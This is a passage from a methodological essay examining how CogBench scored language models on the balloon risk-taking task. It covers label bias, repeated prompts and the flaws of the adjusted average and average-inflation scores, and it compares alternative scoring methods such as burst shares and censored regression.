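There was nothing to gain at either extreme, so LLaMA-2-70 and LLaMA-2-70-chat could play in opposite ways and earn the same points. Meta made the chat version by training LLaMA-2-70 further on conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In other experiments, LLaMA-2-70 tended to choose a smaller sum of money now over a larger one later, while the chat version would wait for the larger one. The chat version also chose more randomly between slot machines. The two models' performance scores were fairly similar throughout, so a benchmark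 that recorded only performance would not have shown these differences.

### Open and proprietary models

Coda-Forno and colleagues expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to take more risks than proprietary ones. They thought the hidden instructions that companies often put before the user's text might make proprietary models more cautious.

They tested this with a regression that predicted a model's average number of inflations from its features. Besides openness, the features they list are the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the length of text a model can take in, and whether its developers had used RLHF or tuned it for conversation or code. The regression also grouped each model with its fine-tuned versions, so that LLaMA-2-7 and the nine models derived from it did not count as ten unrelated models.

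In the preprint, open models inflated the balloon less than proprietary ones after adjusting for the other features (coefficient for being open −0.612 ± 0.11, z = −11.4, p < 0.001). This was the opposite of what Coda-Forno and colleagues expected. In the final version, with 40 models, they still describe open models as "less risk-prone".

There are several reasons not to rely on this result. Only six of the 35 models in the preprint were proprietary, and 24 of the 29 open ones belonged to the LLaMA-2 family. The researchers list the smallest proprietary model at 100 billion parameters and the largest open one at 70 billion, so the regression included no open and proprietary models of the same size. Their table lists GPT-4 and both Claude models as not tuned for conversation, although all three were chat models. If such tuning makes a model inflate more, the regression could have attributed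 part of that effect to being proprietary.

The z value is also surprisingly large. If the regression used one data point per model, openness would account for roughly four-fifths of the variation that the other features left unexplained. The regression may instead have treated each model's ten runs as separate data points. Runs at temperature zero with nearly identical prompts are far from independent, so counting them separately would make the result look much more certain than it is.

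Finally, if nearly every model is at one end of the scale or the other, the coefficient mostly reflects how many models in each group always inflate. It cannot show that proprietary models generally take somewhat more risk. How to interpret it depends on why a model ends up at one end, and there are at least four possible explanations.

### A real attitude to risk

Neither extreme makes sense for a player who understands the game and wants points, however that player feels about risk. This counts against the simplest explanation, which is that some of the models were extremely cautious and others extremely bold.

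The first pump on any balloon risks no points, because the temporary account is empty. A player who pumps a blue balloon once and then collects gets one point 127 times out of 128. The other time, the balloon bursts and the player gets zero, the same as for not pumping at all. So even the most timid player should pump once. A player who never stops pumping is certain to get zero, so there is no gamble even for someone who enjoys risk. Pumping once is never worse than not pumping or never stopping, and it is nearly always better.

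Skipping every balloon could still make sense for a model with a goal other than points. For example, a model that treated the prompt's phrase "without popping the balloon" as a ban on bursts would have a good reason never to pump. It is harder to think of a goal that would favour bursting all 30 balloons.

Some of the cautious models may have been slightly above zero. If the average person makes about 14 pumps per balloon across the three types, as in 2002, one pump per balloon changes the human-normalised score by less than a tenth. A model that pumped each balloon once and collected would therefore score much like one that never pumped, although the first could simply be very cautious.

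Newer models may well have consistent attitudes to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found that five of six models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest across three other tasks. Those models chose among five levels of risk, so they could give moderate answers. To show an attitude to risk in the balloon game, a model would similarly need to stop partway, and at roughly the same point when the researcher rewords the question.

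### Misjudging the odds

Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble estimating the risks. The prompt did not give the odds, so a model had to infer them from earlier balloons or from what it had learned about the game in training.

The seven well-known models could handle odds when a prompt stated them. In one experiment, they were told the contents of two urns and the chance of choosing each, and all of them did well at estimating which urn a coloured ball had come from. However, they gave much more weight to the chance of choosing each urn than to the colour of the ball. A model that treats new evidence this way might also give too little weight to a list of burst balloons.

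The two extremes also leave different records. A model that skips every balloon sees a list of zeros and never learns how many pumps a balloon can take. It fails to explore, and nearly all of the seven models also explored little in CogBench's slot-machine experiment. A model that inflates every balloon until it bursts gets the most informative record possible, because each line shows an exact burst point. By the last balloon, it has 29 lines that all end in an explosion and zero points. A model that still keeps inflating is either not using the record or not choosing on the basis of risk.

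To test this explanation, a researcher could tell the model the bursting rule and the range of each balloon. The researcher could also ask it, before each choice, for the chance that the next pump bursts the balloon, much as Sun and colleagues asked for an assessment of the danger before each decision. If a model gives the right chance and still bursts every balloon, a wrong estimate of the odds does not explain its choices.

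Some later models do well when they are given the odds. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o valued gambles at close to their average payoff. But models don't always adjust their bets to the odds they are given. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two models bet around 90% however favourable the odds were.

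### A preference for one digit

CogBench uses 1 for "skip" and 0 for "inflate", so a model that tends to choose 1 whatever the question would look cautious, and one that tends to choose 0 would look reckless. This kind of label bias is common and can go in either direction, so it could produce both extremes.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured bias towards particular answers in 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. In one test, a model read two sentences and answered 0 if the second was unrelated to the first, 1 if it followed from the first, or 2 if it contradicted the first. Each answer was correct equally often, but the models generally had a strong bias towards 1, and Llama3.1-8B never answered 2. In CogBench, the same bias would look like caution, and the open models there did look more cautious than the proprietary ones. The comparison is only suggestive,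 because 1 always meant "follows from the first" in the sentence test, so the models may have favoured that judgment rather than the digit.

Label bias can also hide a model's ability. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama3.1-8B answered 59% correctly. Bhatt and Ivanova used 100 sample questions to measure how strongly it favoured each answer, then subtracted that preference from its scores, which raised its accuracy to about 88%. Label bias could hide a model's ability in the balloon game in the same way.

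A preference for one digit over the other might even explain why the two LLaMA-2-70 models differed in patience. In nearly all the sample questions that Coda-Forno and colleagues print for the experiment on waiting for money, option 1 is to receive or pay the money sooner and option 2 is to do so later. A model that favours 1 would look impatient there and cautious in the balloon game. Further training can change such preferences a good deal. On the reading questions, the bias of Llama3.1-8B was about three times that of its instruction-tuned version. The difference in patience is therefore weak evidence that the two models had different characters.

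More recent models have the same problem, though less severely. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of personality and risk tests designed for people. On the personality tests, a tendency to favour one end of the scale, whatever the question, accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. On the researchers' scale, this bias averaged 0.51 on the risk tests and 0.30 on the personality tests. It was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open ones, but was still substantial even in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" in current models, including models trained to reason before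 answering.

The standard check is to swap the labels. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the models' results reversed when the researchers made "No" the label for a positive judgment. In the balloon game, 1 would mean "inflate" in half of the runs.

The order of the options could matter too, because CogBench always lists "skip" first. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers moved the correct answer between positions A, B, C and D and found that some models avoided D. They could not tell whether those models avoided the letter or the last position, because D was always last. Testing the balloon game properly therefore takes four prompts:

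| Options in the prompt | A model that always answers 1 | A model that always picks the first option | A model that always wants to inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to skip, 0 to inflate (CogBench) | Skips | Skips | Inflates |
| 0 to skip, 1 to inflate | Inflates | Skips | Inflates |
| 0 to inflate, 1 to skip | Skips | Inflates | Inflates |
| 1 to inflate, 0 to skip | Inflates | Inflates | Inflates |

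The researcher has to compare the four prompts with one another, not just average over them. A model that always answers 1 would inflate in half of the prompts, so the average alone would make it look like a moderate risk-taker when it is not.

Researchers also can't borrow a correction from another test, so they have to measure the bias in the balloon game itself. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one model or prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit only about one time in ten.

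### The same question before every pump

The fourth explanation is the test procedure. The printed question doesn't include a pump count. If the program repeated that question before every pump, a model at temperature zero would give the same answer each time, so it could only skip a balloon or pump it until it burst, whatever its attitude to risk.

Temperature zero would also exaggerate small preferences. Suppose the question never changes and the model has a fixed probability p of answering "inflate". If the program picks answers at random according to the model's probabilities, the model will average p/(1 − p) pumps per balloon if no balloon bursts. At temperature zero, it will always inflate if p is above 50% and never inflate if p is below 50%.

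| Probability of "inflate" | Play at temperature zero | Average intended pumps with random sampling | Blue balloons burst with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Skips every balloon | About 1 | 0.8% |
| 51% | Bursts every balloon | About 1 | 0.8% |
| 90% | Bursts every balloon | 9 | 7% |
| 99% | Bursts every balloon | 99 | 56% |

The models in the first two rows are almost identical, but CogBench would put them at opposite ends of its risk scale. A slight preference for one digit would be enough to separate them. Label bias and repetition together could therefore produce all-or-nothing play in a model that has no attitude to risk.

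Repetition cannot fully explain the extreme results, however, because the prompt changes from one balloon to the next. The letter may be different, and the record gets longer. A model could therefore skip some balloons and burst others, which would put its average in the middle. If a model bursts all 30, something else must keep its answer the same, such as a strong preference for 0 or a failure to use the record.

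Instead of repeating the question unchanged, the program may have kept the model's earlier answers in the prompt. Repetition could still have played a part, since language models tend to continue patterns, and a long row of 0s makes another 0 more likely. But in that case the model could have stopped partway.

The game records should show whether the question ever changed. If it never did, no balloon could end with points in the bank, so a single balloon collected after three pumps would rule out strict repetition. Printing two consecutive prompts from the program would be a more direct test.

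### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once, so a researcher should change one thing at a time. The table gives the most likely results for a model that bursts every balloon. Each column assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Change to the game | Real attitude to risk | Misjudged odds | Preference for 0 | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the digits | Still inflates | Still inflates | Skips | Still all or nothing |
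| Show the number of pumps so far | Little change | Little change | Little change | Can stop partway |
| Show the count and state the odds | Little change | Stops nearer the best point | Little change | Can stop partway |
| Sample the answers at random | Little change if the attitude is strong | Little change if the mistake is firm | Little change if the preference is strong | Pump counts vary widely |
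| Show the count and say that the balloon will burst on the fifth pump and not before | Collects after four | Collects after four | Bursts it | Collects after four |

A researcher should add the count before the odds, because a player cannot use the odds without the count. If both were added at once and the model began to stop partway, it would be unclear which had made the difference.

Sampling gives more information if the researcher looks at the whole spread of stopping points. A model that keeps no count of its pumps has the same chance of stopping before each one, so it stops most often at zero and steadily less often at higher numbers. If a model is following a plan, such as stopping at about 20 pumps, its stopping points should cluster around that number.

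The balloon that is certain to burst on the fifth pump involves no risk. Anyone who wants points should collect after four pumps, whatever their attitude to risk, and this takes no knowledge of probability. A model that fails this test is not yet playing the game, so its score on ordinary balloons doesn't measure its attitude to risk. The balloon also tests models that never pump, because they turn down four points they could have collected without risk.

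### Newer models

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which reads models' answers from probabilities, includes a later balloon game. It tests four small open models, one each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 families. Each model states in advance how many pumps it would make. This avoids asking the same question repeatedly, but the study therefore cannot show whether these models would go to an extreme when deciding one pump at a time.

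The researchers compared the probability of answers above and below half the maximum number of pumps, so the scores rest on bare numbers, which the models rarely gave as replies. All the valid answers together had only about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% in a similar card game. CogBench also forced its models to answer in one token, and some of them might have chosen differently in a full sentence.

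The study also found that a preference for large numbers can look like a preference for risk. The researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it runs. Patterns built from instructions to take or avoid risk shifted the models' choices in the balloon and card games. When the researchers removed the parts of these patterns linked to surface cues, such as choosing larger quantities, only 32% of the effect remained (95% interval 18% to 47%). Asking for a number of pumps therefore does not remove response bias. A model that favours large numbers will appear to seek risk, just as one that favours 0 does in CogBench.

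Cao and colleagues' version for current models does proceed one pump at a time and show the points at stake, but their results are averaged over many tasks, so they don't show how the models played the balloon task. The extremes are therefore documented only for models from 2024 or earlier.

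## Why does the adjusted score fail for a model that always inflates, and does the average number of inflations repair it?

Coda-Forno and colleagues write in CogBench's appendix that the 2002 study used the adjusted average, but that this score does not allow for players who always inflate, "which is the case for some LLMs". They therefore report the average number of inflation attempts instead.

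The adjusted average fails for models that always inflate. But Lejuez and colleagues had already set aside its replacement, the average number of inflations, in 2002 because bursts cut the count short, and it still has that fault.

### Zero divided by zero

A model that always inflates bursts every balloon, so its adjusted score is 0/0, which is undefined. The researcher has to decide what to record.

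A model that always inflates can easily be given an adjusted average of zero by accident, because a program written to avoid dividing by zero may return zero automatically. But zero is the correct adjusted average for a model that skips every balloon, so the boldest player would tie with the most cautious one.

In CogBench, the adjusted score could have hidden the difference between LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version, which earned the same points by playing in opposite ways. If one of them skipped every balloon and the other burst every balloon, both would have zero points and a recorded adjusted average of zero. Their average inflations would still differ, at 0 and about 28.5.

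Another option is to leave out the model that always inflates. This removes only the boldest players, which can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose ten open models and ten proprietary models play with blue balloons, which have a range of 128. Six of the open models always inflate and four stop at 20 pumps, while all ten proprietary models stop at 30. Without the six always-inflating models, the adjusted averages are 20 for the open group and 30 for the proprietary group, so the proprietary models look bolder. The average number of inflations, which includes all twenty models, is 46.1 for the open group and 26.6 for the proprietary group.

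A missing score would also have affected another CogBench analysis, in which Coda-Forno and colleagues use all ten of a model's behavioural scores to calculate how far its behaviour is from that of people. On average, this distance was 11.7% smaller for models trained with human feedback than for the others. Without a balloon score for some models, the researchers would have had to leave either those models or the balloon game out of the calculation.

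Researchers who study people sometimes leave out extreme players. Young and McCoy excluded a student who collected on only one of 250 balloons, but kept three who eventually settled on the same number of pumps for every balloon, usually one. Excluding one student from a sample of 114 makes little difference, but extreme play was the main finding from the balloon game in CogBench.

A researcher could also record the top of the range, 128 for a blue balloon, reasoning that a model that never stops would pump at least that many times. This puts the always-inflating model at the correct end of the scale, but it doesn't fix the score of a model that plays almost the same way. If a model bursts nine blue balloons and skips the tenth, its only unburst balloon has zero pumps, so its adjusted average is 0, whereas it would have scored 128 if it had burst the tenth as well.

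No substitute for 0/0 can solve this, because the adjusted average ignores the nine balloons that burst.

### Bold players who sometimes stop

A player doesn't have to inflate forever to end up without a score. Someone who always intends t pumps bursts any given balloon with a chance of t/N, so the chance of bursting all n balloons is

(t/N)ⁿ.

A player who intends 120 pumps on each of ten blue balloons has a (120/128)¹⁰, or 52%, chance of bursting all ten. The table gives this chance for other intended numbers of pumps and other numbers of balloons. One CogBench run has ten balloons with a range of 128, a common version for people has thirty balloons, and ten CogBench runs together have a hundred.

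| Intended pumps on every blue balloon | 10 balloons | 30 balloons | 100 balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 96 | 5.6% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |
| 112 | 26% | 1.8% | Almost 0 |
| 120 | 52% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A researcher can therefore get an adjusted average for most models that pump many times by pooling each model's ten runs before calculating it. Averaging ten separate scores works less well, since about half the runs of a model that tries to pump each balloon 120 times would have no score. Neither method helps with a model that never stops, because it bursts every balloon and leaves none to average.

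The smaller ranges cause the same problem at far fewer pumps. A model that stops at 20 pumps on every balloon is cautious on a range of 128, where it bursts about one balloon in six. On a range of 8, it bursts every balloon, so it has no adjusted average. If the researcher pools the three types, the score is 20, and the researcher can't tell from it that a third of the balloons were certain to burst.

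### Six players compared

The next table gives the expected results of six strategies for blue balloons. In the last strategy, the player decides at random before each balloon whether to skip it or inflate it until it bursts.

| Player | Points per balloon | Adjusted average | Average inflations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never inflates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always intends 32 pumps | 24 | 32 | 28.1 |
| Always intends 64 pumps | 32 | 64 | 48.3 |
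| Always intends 96 pumps | 24 | 96 | 60.4 |
| Always inflates | 0 | Undefined | 64.5 |
| Skips or bursts each balloon, at even odds | 0 | 0 | 32.3 |

Average inflations give every player a score, and they put the first five players in the right order. This holds for any two players with fixed intentions. Raising the intention from t pumps to t + 1 adds one pump on every balloon that has survived the first t, so it raises average inflations by

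(N − t)/N.

This is above zero for every t below N, so the player with the higher intention always has the higher expected score. The points score is the same for intentions of 32 and 96, so it cannot show which of those two players has the higher intention.

The average number of inflations also handles all-or-nothing play better than the adjusted average does. If a model bursts a share q of the blue balloons and skips the rest, its average number of inflations is 64.5 × q, which rises steadily with q. Its adjusted average is 0 for every q below 1 and undefined when q is 1. For the extreme players that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, the adjusted average is therefore useless, and the average number of inflations is a reasonable substitute.

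### Why bold players look alike

The highest expected score on blue balloons is 64.5, the average burst point, because a model that never stops inflates every balloon until it bursts. Its score therefore depends only on the balloons. If the researcher doubled the maximum burst point to 256, that model would score 128.5 with the same behaviour. The researcher can tell from the score that the model never stopped before a burst, but not how much further it would have gone.

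The scores also get closer together as they approach this ceiling. By the formula above, the first intended pump adds a full point to average inflations, the 65th adds half a point, and the 128th adds less than a hundredth. Going from 0 to 32 intended pumps raises the score by 28.1, and the next three steps of 32 raise it by 20.1, 12.1 and 4.1. Judged by score alone, a player who intends 96 pumps therefore looks nearly as bold as one who never stops, although the first banks 24 points per balloon and the second banks nothing.

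Luck makes these small gaps harder to see. The burst points of blue balloons have a standard deviation of about 37, so an always-inflating model's average number of inflations over ten blue balloons has a standard deviation of 11.7. Over the hundred blue balloons in ten CogBench runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 3.7, which is still almost as large as the gap of 4.1 between this model and one that stops at 96. If the program draws new burst points for each model, the model that stops at 96 will have the higher average about one time in five.

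If every model gets the same burst points, as people did in the study by Lejuez and colleagues, a player with a higher fixed intention can't have a lower average than another player, because it makes at least as many pumps on every balloon. The gap between their averages would still be small.

Luck matters much less for cautious players. If a player intends 32 pumps on each of 100 blue balloons, its average number of pumps has a standard deviation of only 0.8. Intending one more pump would raise that average by about 0.75, so the typical error is equivalent to about one intended pump. The equivalent error is about four pumps for a player who intends 64 and about thirteen for one who intends 96. The average is therefore least precise for the models that a study of reckless behaviour would most want to compare.

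### A moderate score without moderate play

The even-odds player in the table averages 32.3 inflations. A player who always stops at about 38 pumps gets the same score, but banks almost 27 points per balloon, while the even-odds player banks none.

The steady player, which collects about 70% of the balloons, is fairly cautious. The other player goes to an extreme on every balloon, passing up a nearly safe point on half of them and losing everything on the other half. A researcher who looked only at average inflations would call both players fairly cautious.

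The even-odds player also shows that the average number of inflations is guaranteed to rank players correctly only when each player intends the same number on every balloon. If skipping counts as an intention of 0 and inflating until the burst counts as 128, this player's average intention is 64. A player who always intends 40 inflations has a lower average intention but a higher score, 33.9 against 32.3. Bursts cut short the even-odds player's inflating, and the balloons it skips add no inflations to make up for the loss.

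The adjusted average does worse here, since it gives the even-odds player a zero, but the mistake is easier to spot. A score of zero obviously contradicts a long row of burst balloons, whereas 32.3 looks ordinary.

If CogBench's program did repeat the same question before every pump, a moderate risk score there would reflect how many balloons the model inflated, not how far it was willing to inflate each one.

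### Three ranges in one number

CogBench's risk score combines all three ranges. The next table gives the expected average inflations for two players, with the three ranges weighted equally.

| Range | Always stops at the best point | Always inflates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 12.25 | 16.5 |
| 128 | 48.25 | 64.5 |
| All three | 21.25 | 28.5 |

The best player scores 21.25, about three quarters of the maximum. A model that scores well above this is inflating too much to earn the most points, but the scores for playing perfectly and for losing everything are close together.

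The balloons with a range of 128 account for three quarters of both players' totals, so the score depends mostly on a third of the balloons. A model that inflated each of these until it burst and skipped all the others would average 21.5, almost exactly the best player's score, but bank no points. A model that instead burst every balloon with a range of 8 or 32 and skipped the rest would average 7 and look very cautious, although it would have burst 20 of its 30 balloons.

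The balloon letters could produce such a pattern. Suppose a model always inflates balloons labelled A and skips B and C. Its expected score in a run is 1.5, 5.5 or 21.5, depending on whether the shuffle gives A a range of 8, 32 or 128. Over many runs the average is 9.5, but ten runs may not be enough to even out the differences.

Reporting a separate average for each of the three ranges would avoid most of this confusion. It would also show whether a model becomes more careful on balloons that burst early, which the 2002 study used as evidence that people respond to risk.

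### Comparing models with people

The usual formula for human-normalised scores like CogBench's, which put a random player at 0 and the average person at 1, is

(model's score − random player's score) / (average person's score − random player's score).

A result of 2 means the gap between the model and the random player is twice the gap between people and the random player.

If the random player tosses a coin before each pump, its expected number of inflations can be calculated. It makes pump i only if the coin has come up "inflate" i times in a row, which has a chance of (1/2)ⁱ, and the balloon has survived the previous i − 1 pumps, which has a chance of 1 − (i − 1)/N. Multiplying these chances and summing over all pumps gives 0.99 inflations on a range of 128, 0.97 on 32 and 0.88 on 8. The average across the three ranges is about 0.95. A score of 0 therefore corresponds to about one inflation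 per balloon, and a model that never inflates scores slightly below 0.

The human score is less certain because Coda-Forno and colleagues do not state in their preprint whose results define the value of 1 for the balloon game, or whether they scored those people by average inflations. They do specify the human data for their urn experiment, where they compared the models with people's first trials. They misstate the number of balloons in the 2002 game, so the human data for the balloon game may come from a later study.

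The best-known human averages, 28, 11 and 3.5 pumps, are adjusted averages, and their mean over the three ranges is 14.2. A player who aimed to stop at these points would make only 12.4 inflations per balloon on average, because some balloons would burst first. Putting 14.2 into the formula alongside a model's average inflations would therefore be a mistake.

Using a human score from the wrong balloons would be worse. Most later studies of people used only the range of 128, so a researcher looking for a typical human score is likely to find a number near 28. The table below gives the formula's results for four players with a human score of 12.4, 14.2 or 28.

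| Player | Average inflations, all three ranges | Human score 12.4 (same formula) | Human score 14.2 (adjusted average) | Human score 28 (adjusted average, range 128 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never inflates | 0 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Stops at the 2002 averages | 12.4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Always stops at the best point | 21.25 | 1.77 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Always inflates | 28.5 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 1.02 |

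Only the column for 12.4 treats people and models alike. With a human score of 14.2, a model that plays like the average person looks 13% less willing to take risks than people. With 28, that model looks less than half as willing, and a model that bursts every balloon looks like an ordinary person. The human score therefore affects any claim that a model is more or less cautious than people, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models, whose order is the same in all three columns.

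This mistake can also change which models seem most human. With a human score of 12.4, a model that always inflates is 1.40 away from the average person, and a model that never inflates is 1.08 away. With a human score of 28, the always-inflating model is only 0.02 away. An overall measure of distance from people, such as the one Coda-Forno and colleagues calculate from all ten scores, could be wrong for the same reason if it uses human-normalised scores.

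*Centaur* (2024), the preprint about the language model trained on Psych-101, reuses CogBench's scores in human-normalised form, so any problem with the human balloon score would also affect its comparison.

A researcher needs the full records of people's games to get a comparable human score, including the number of pumps on each burst balloon. The people should also have played with the same three ranges and bursting rule. Whether to count the pump that bursts each balloon is less important, since leaving it out would lower the human score only from 12.4 to about 12.1.

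### When is the new score the better choice?

De Groot's objection that the average number of inflations understates the number players intend applies to models as much as to people. If every model in a study consistently stopped partway, there would be no good reason to give up the adjusted average.

But the objection assumes players like the people in these studies, who seldom play at the extremes. Some of the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested burst every balloon. A score that is too low is better than no score, and far better than giving a zero to a model that bursts everything. They were right to replace the adjusted average for these models, although they do not mention what the replacement loses.

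The original score, the adjusted average, may be useful again for newer models. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that leading models from 2026 tend to be more stable, more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones. They attribute the greater stability and consistency to models more often choosing the option with the highest average payoff. In the balloon game, a model that knew the range and chose this way would stop at 64 pumps on a blue balloon. It would burst all ten blue balloons in fewer than one run in a thousand, so the adjusted average would nearly always exist and be accurate. If the model had to learn the range from experience, the number of pumps it intended to make would vary during the game, and the adjusted average would be somewhat too low.

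The average number of inflations is a sound way to rank models if each model aims for a fairly fixed number of inflations on each type of balloon. The models must also play with the same ranges and bursting rule, and with either the same burst points or enough balloons for luck to even out. The score also works if every model plays all or nothing, but then it measures the share of balloons a model inflates. In a mixed group, a middling score could mean either kind of play, so the researcher has to look at the individual balloons before interpreting it.

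Even when the average ranks models correctly, the gaps between their scores are misleading. On blue balloons, a 4-point gap could mean that two models intended 10 and 14 pumps, or 96 and 128. A regression on average inflations, like the one Coda-Forno and colleagues used to compare open and proprietary models, treats these two differences as equal. If a new instruction raised every model's intention by 10 pumps, it would seem to have a large effect on cautious models and very little on bold ones.

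## Which other scores could be used, and what should a study report?

Average inflations give a score even to a model that always inflates, but they give bold players similar scores and can make all-or-nothing play look moderate. Researchers have several other ways to score the game. Some need only the record of an ordinary game, while others change the game or need access to the probabilities behind a model's answers.

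### The share of balloons burst

The simplest alternative is to count the bursts. Under the standard bursting rule, a player who intends t pumps has a t/N chance of bursting the balloon, so multiplying the share of balloons that burst by N estimates the intended number of pumps. If a player bursts 30 of 100 blue balloons, the estimate is 0.30 × 128, or about 38 pumps.

Unlike either pump average, this estimate stays correct on average when the intended number of pumps varies between balloons. The earlier player who intended 32 pumps on half the blue balloons and 96 on the other half burst 50% of them. The estimate is therefore half of 128, or 64, which matches the player's true average intention. Both pump averages were too low.

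The drawback is noise, because each balloon contributes only a yes or a no. The table compares the scores by their typical error from luck alone, measured in intended pumps, over 100 blue balloons whose burst points are newly drawn.

| Intended pumps on every balloon | Error using the share burst | Error using average inflations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 96 | 5.5 | 13 |

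The average number of inflations is therefore a better measure for cautious players, and the share of balloons that burst is better for bold ones. The error for a player who intends 64 pumps grows to about 20 with only the ten blue balloons of a single CogBench run, so researchers need to pool runs.

A model that always inflates bursts every balloon, so its estimate is 128, the top of the range. If it bursts all of 100 blue balloons, and the balloons are independent, the 95% lower bound on its average intention is about 124 pumps. A model that stops at 96 would almost never burst all 100.

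The share of balloons that burst has to be reported separately for each range, because stopping at the same number of pumps leads to far more bursts on a small range than on a large one. Converting this share into pumps also requires the standard bursting rule.

In studies of people, the number of bursts has revealed differences that the adjusted average missed. *Individual Differences in Risky Decision-Making Among Seniors Reflect Increased Reward Sensitivity* (Cavanagh, Neville and colleagues, 2012) compared 23 young adults with 29 people over 60. Each pump had a 2.5% chance of bursting the balloon in one block of 40 balloons and a 5% chance in the other. The age groups did not differ in average pumps on collected balloons or in money earned, but they burst different numbers of balloons in the 5% block. In that block, bursts also became more common with age among the older players. This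 could happen if the older players' boldest attempts ended in bursts, which the average excludes.

Some studies already report both numbers, including *Knowing Where to Draw the Line*, which examines perception in risk-takers. Young and McCoy argue that researchers who do not use censored regression must report differences in burst rates.

### Counting a burst as "at least this many"

Censored regression uses both the pump counts and the bursts. The researcher first assumes a general shape for the player's intentions, such as a bell curve, and then looks for the version of that shape that best fits the record. If T is the intended number of pumps on a balloon, each balloon contributes one factor:

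collected after t pumps: P(T = t)

burst on pump x: P(T ≥ x)

For the five balloons in CogBench's sample record, the product is

P(T = 1) × P(T = 4) × P(T ≥ 7) × P(T = 5) × P(T ≥ 9).

The best-fitting version is the one that makes this product largest. Suppose all five balloons are of the same type and the player has the same chance, s, of stopping before every pump. The player pumped 26 times and stopped three times, so the product is (1 − s)²⁶ × s³. It is largest when s is 3/29, or about 10%, which implies an average intention of 26/3, or about 8.7 pumps. If the intended numbers of pumps follow a bell curve instead, the best estimate is about 6.3. Both estimates are above the adjusted average of 3.3 and the average inflations of 5.2. They differ because the researcher has to guess how far the player would have gone on the two burst balloons.

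De Groot makes the general point that models that allow for censoring predict with less bias than models that ignore it, but are only as sound as their assumptions. Young and McCoy assumed a gamma distribution, a curve with a long upper tail. It suits people who pump at least once, but it doesn't allow for zero pumps, so a researcher could not use it unchanged for a language model that skips balloons.

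Coon and Lee developed a Bayesian version of the method, with code for R, MATLAB and JASP, a free statistics program with menus. It estimates each player's risk propensity, meaning how far the player tends to go, and behavioural consistency, meaning how much this varies between balloons. The consistency estimate helps distinguish steady players from erratic ones who have the same average.

In *A Bayesian Method for Measuring Risk Taking*, Coon and Lee tested the method with a parameter recovery study, in which they simulated players with known settings, scored the games and checked whether they could recover those settings. The adjusted average came out too low. They also applied the method to real data, comparing smokers with non-smokers and testing whether risk propensity is related to people's own ratings of how risky various activities are.

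### When every balloon bursts

Censored regression cannot give a definite score to a language model that always inflates. The likelihood of its record contains only factors of the form P(T ≥ x), and these all increase with the assumed intention, so no finite intention fits best.

If a player intends the same number of pumps for every balloon and bursts ten blue ones, the one that lasts longest will burst at about the 117th pump on average. In that case, the player must have intended at least 117 pumps, but every number from 117 upwards fits the record equally well, so the game gives only a lower bound on the intention.

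A Bayesian analysis will still produce a number, because it starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the game. Suppose one researcher's prior is that every intention from 0 to 128 is equally likely, and another's is the same for 0 to 1,000. After the same ten bursts, the first researcher's average estimate is 122.5 pumps and the second's is 558.5, a difference due entirely to their priors.

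Whether a prior matters depends on the experiment. *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood* (2019), a cautionary note on models of thinking, illustrates this kind of problem with the balloon game. Young and McCoy's prior for the typical player was centred on about four pumps, with most of its weight between half a pump and 29. Their students collected most of their balloons, so the data could easily outweigh the prior. In their second experiment, they compared some narrower priors with uninformative ones and got nearly identical results. A model that always inflates never collects a balloon, so its data would set no upper limit on the estimate, and a prior like the one centred on four pumps would pull the estimate down.

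Coon and Lee's method is also hierarchical, which means that it estimates all the players together and pulls uncertain estimates towards those of the rest of the group. This helps with people who have played only a few balloons. In a study of language models, though, the score of a model that always inflates would depend partly on which other models the researcher had included. It is safer to report the lower bound as a lower bound, or to repeat the analysis with a very different prior and show both results.

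### Asking for a number in advance

A researcher can change the game to record how many pumps a player intended, rather than estimating that number when the balloon bursts. In the automatic version by Pleskac and colleagues, players state the number before each balloon inflates.

Pleskac and colleagues compared this version with the ordinary one and found that it gave unbiased averages and that its scores were still related to substance use. Young and McCoy report that players of this version also asked for slightly more pumps than players of the ordinary version made by hand, even when Pleskac and colleagues capped the requested numbers at the burst point to make the comparison fair.

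Researchers also have to watch for other changes to the game, such as what players are told. Pleskac and colleagues found that players took more risk when they learned the best strategy and received full feedback after each balloon. Many later studies include such help. In *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART*, players read that 64 was the ideal number of pumps, and after each balloon they learned where it would have burst. In *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions*, players were told that balloons burst after 64 pumps on average. Young and McCoy point to a large gap between two studies of the automatic game. The adjusted average was 56 pumps when players knew the best number and 33 when they did not, so the higher score may largely measure willingness to follow advice.

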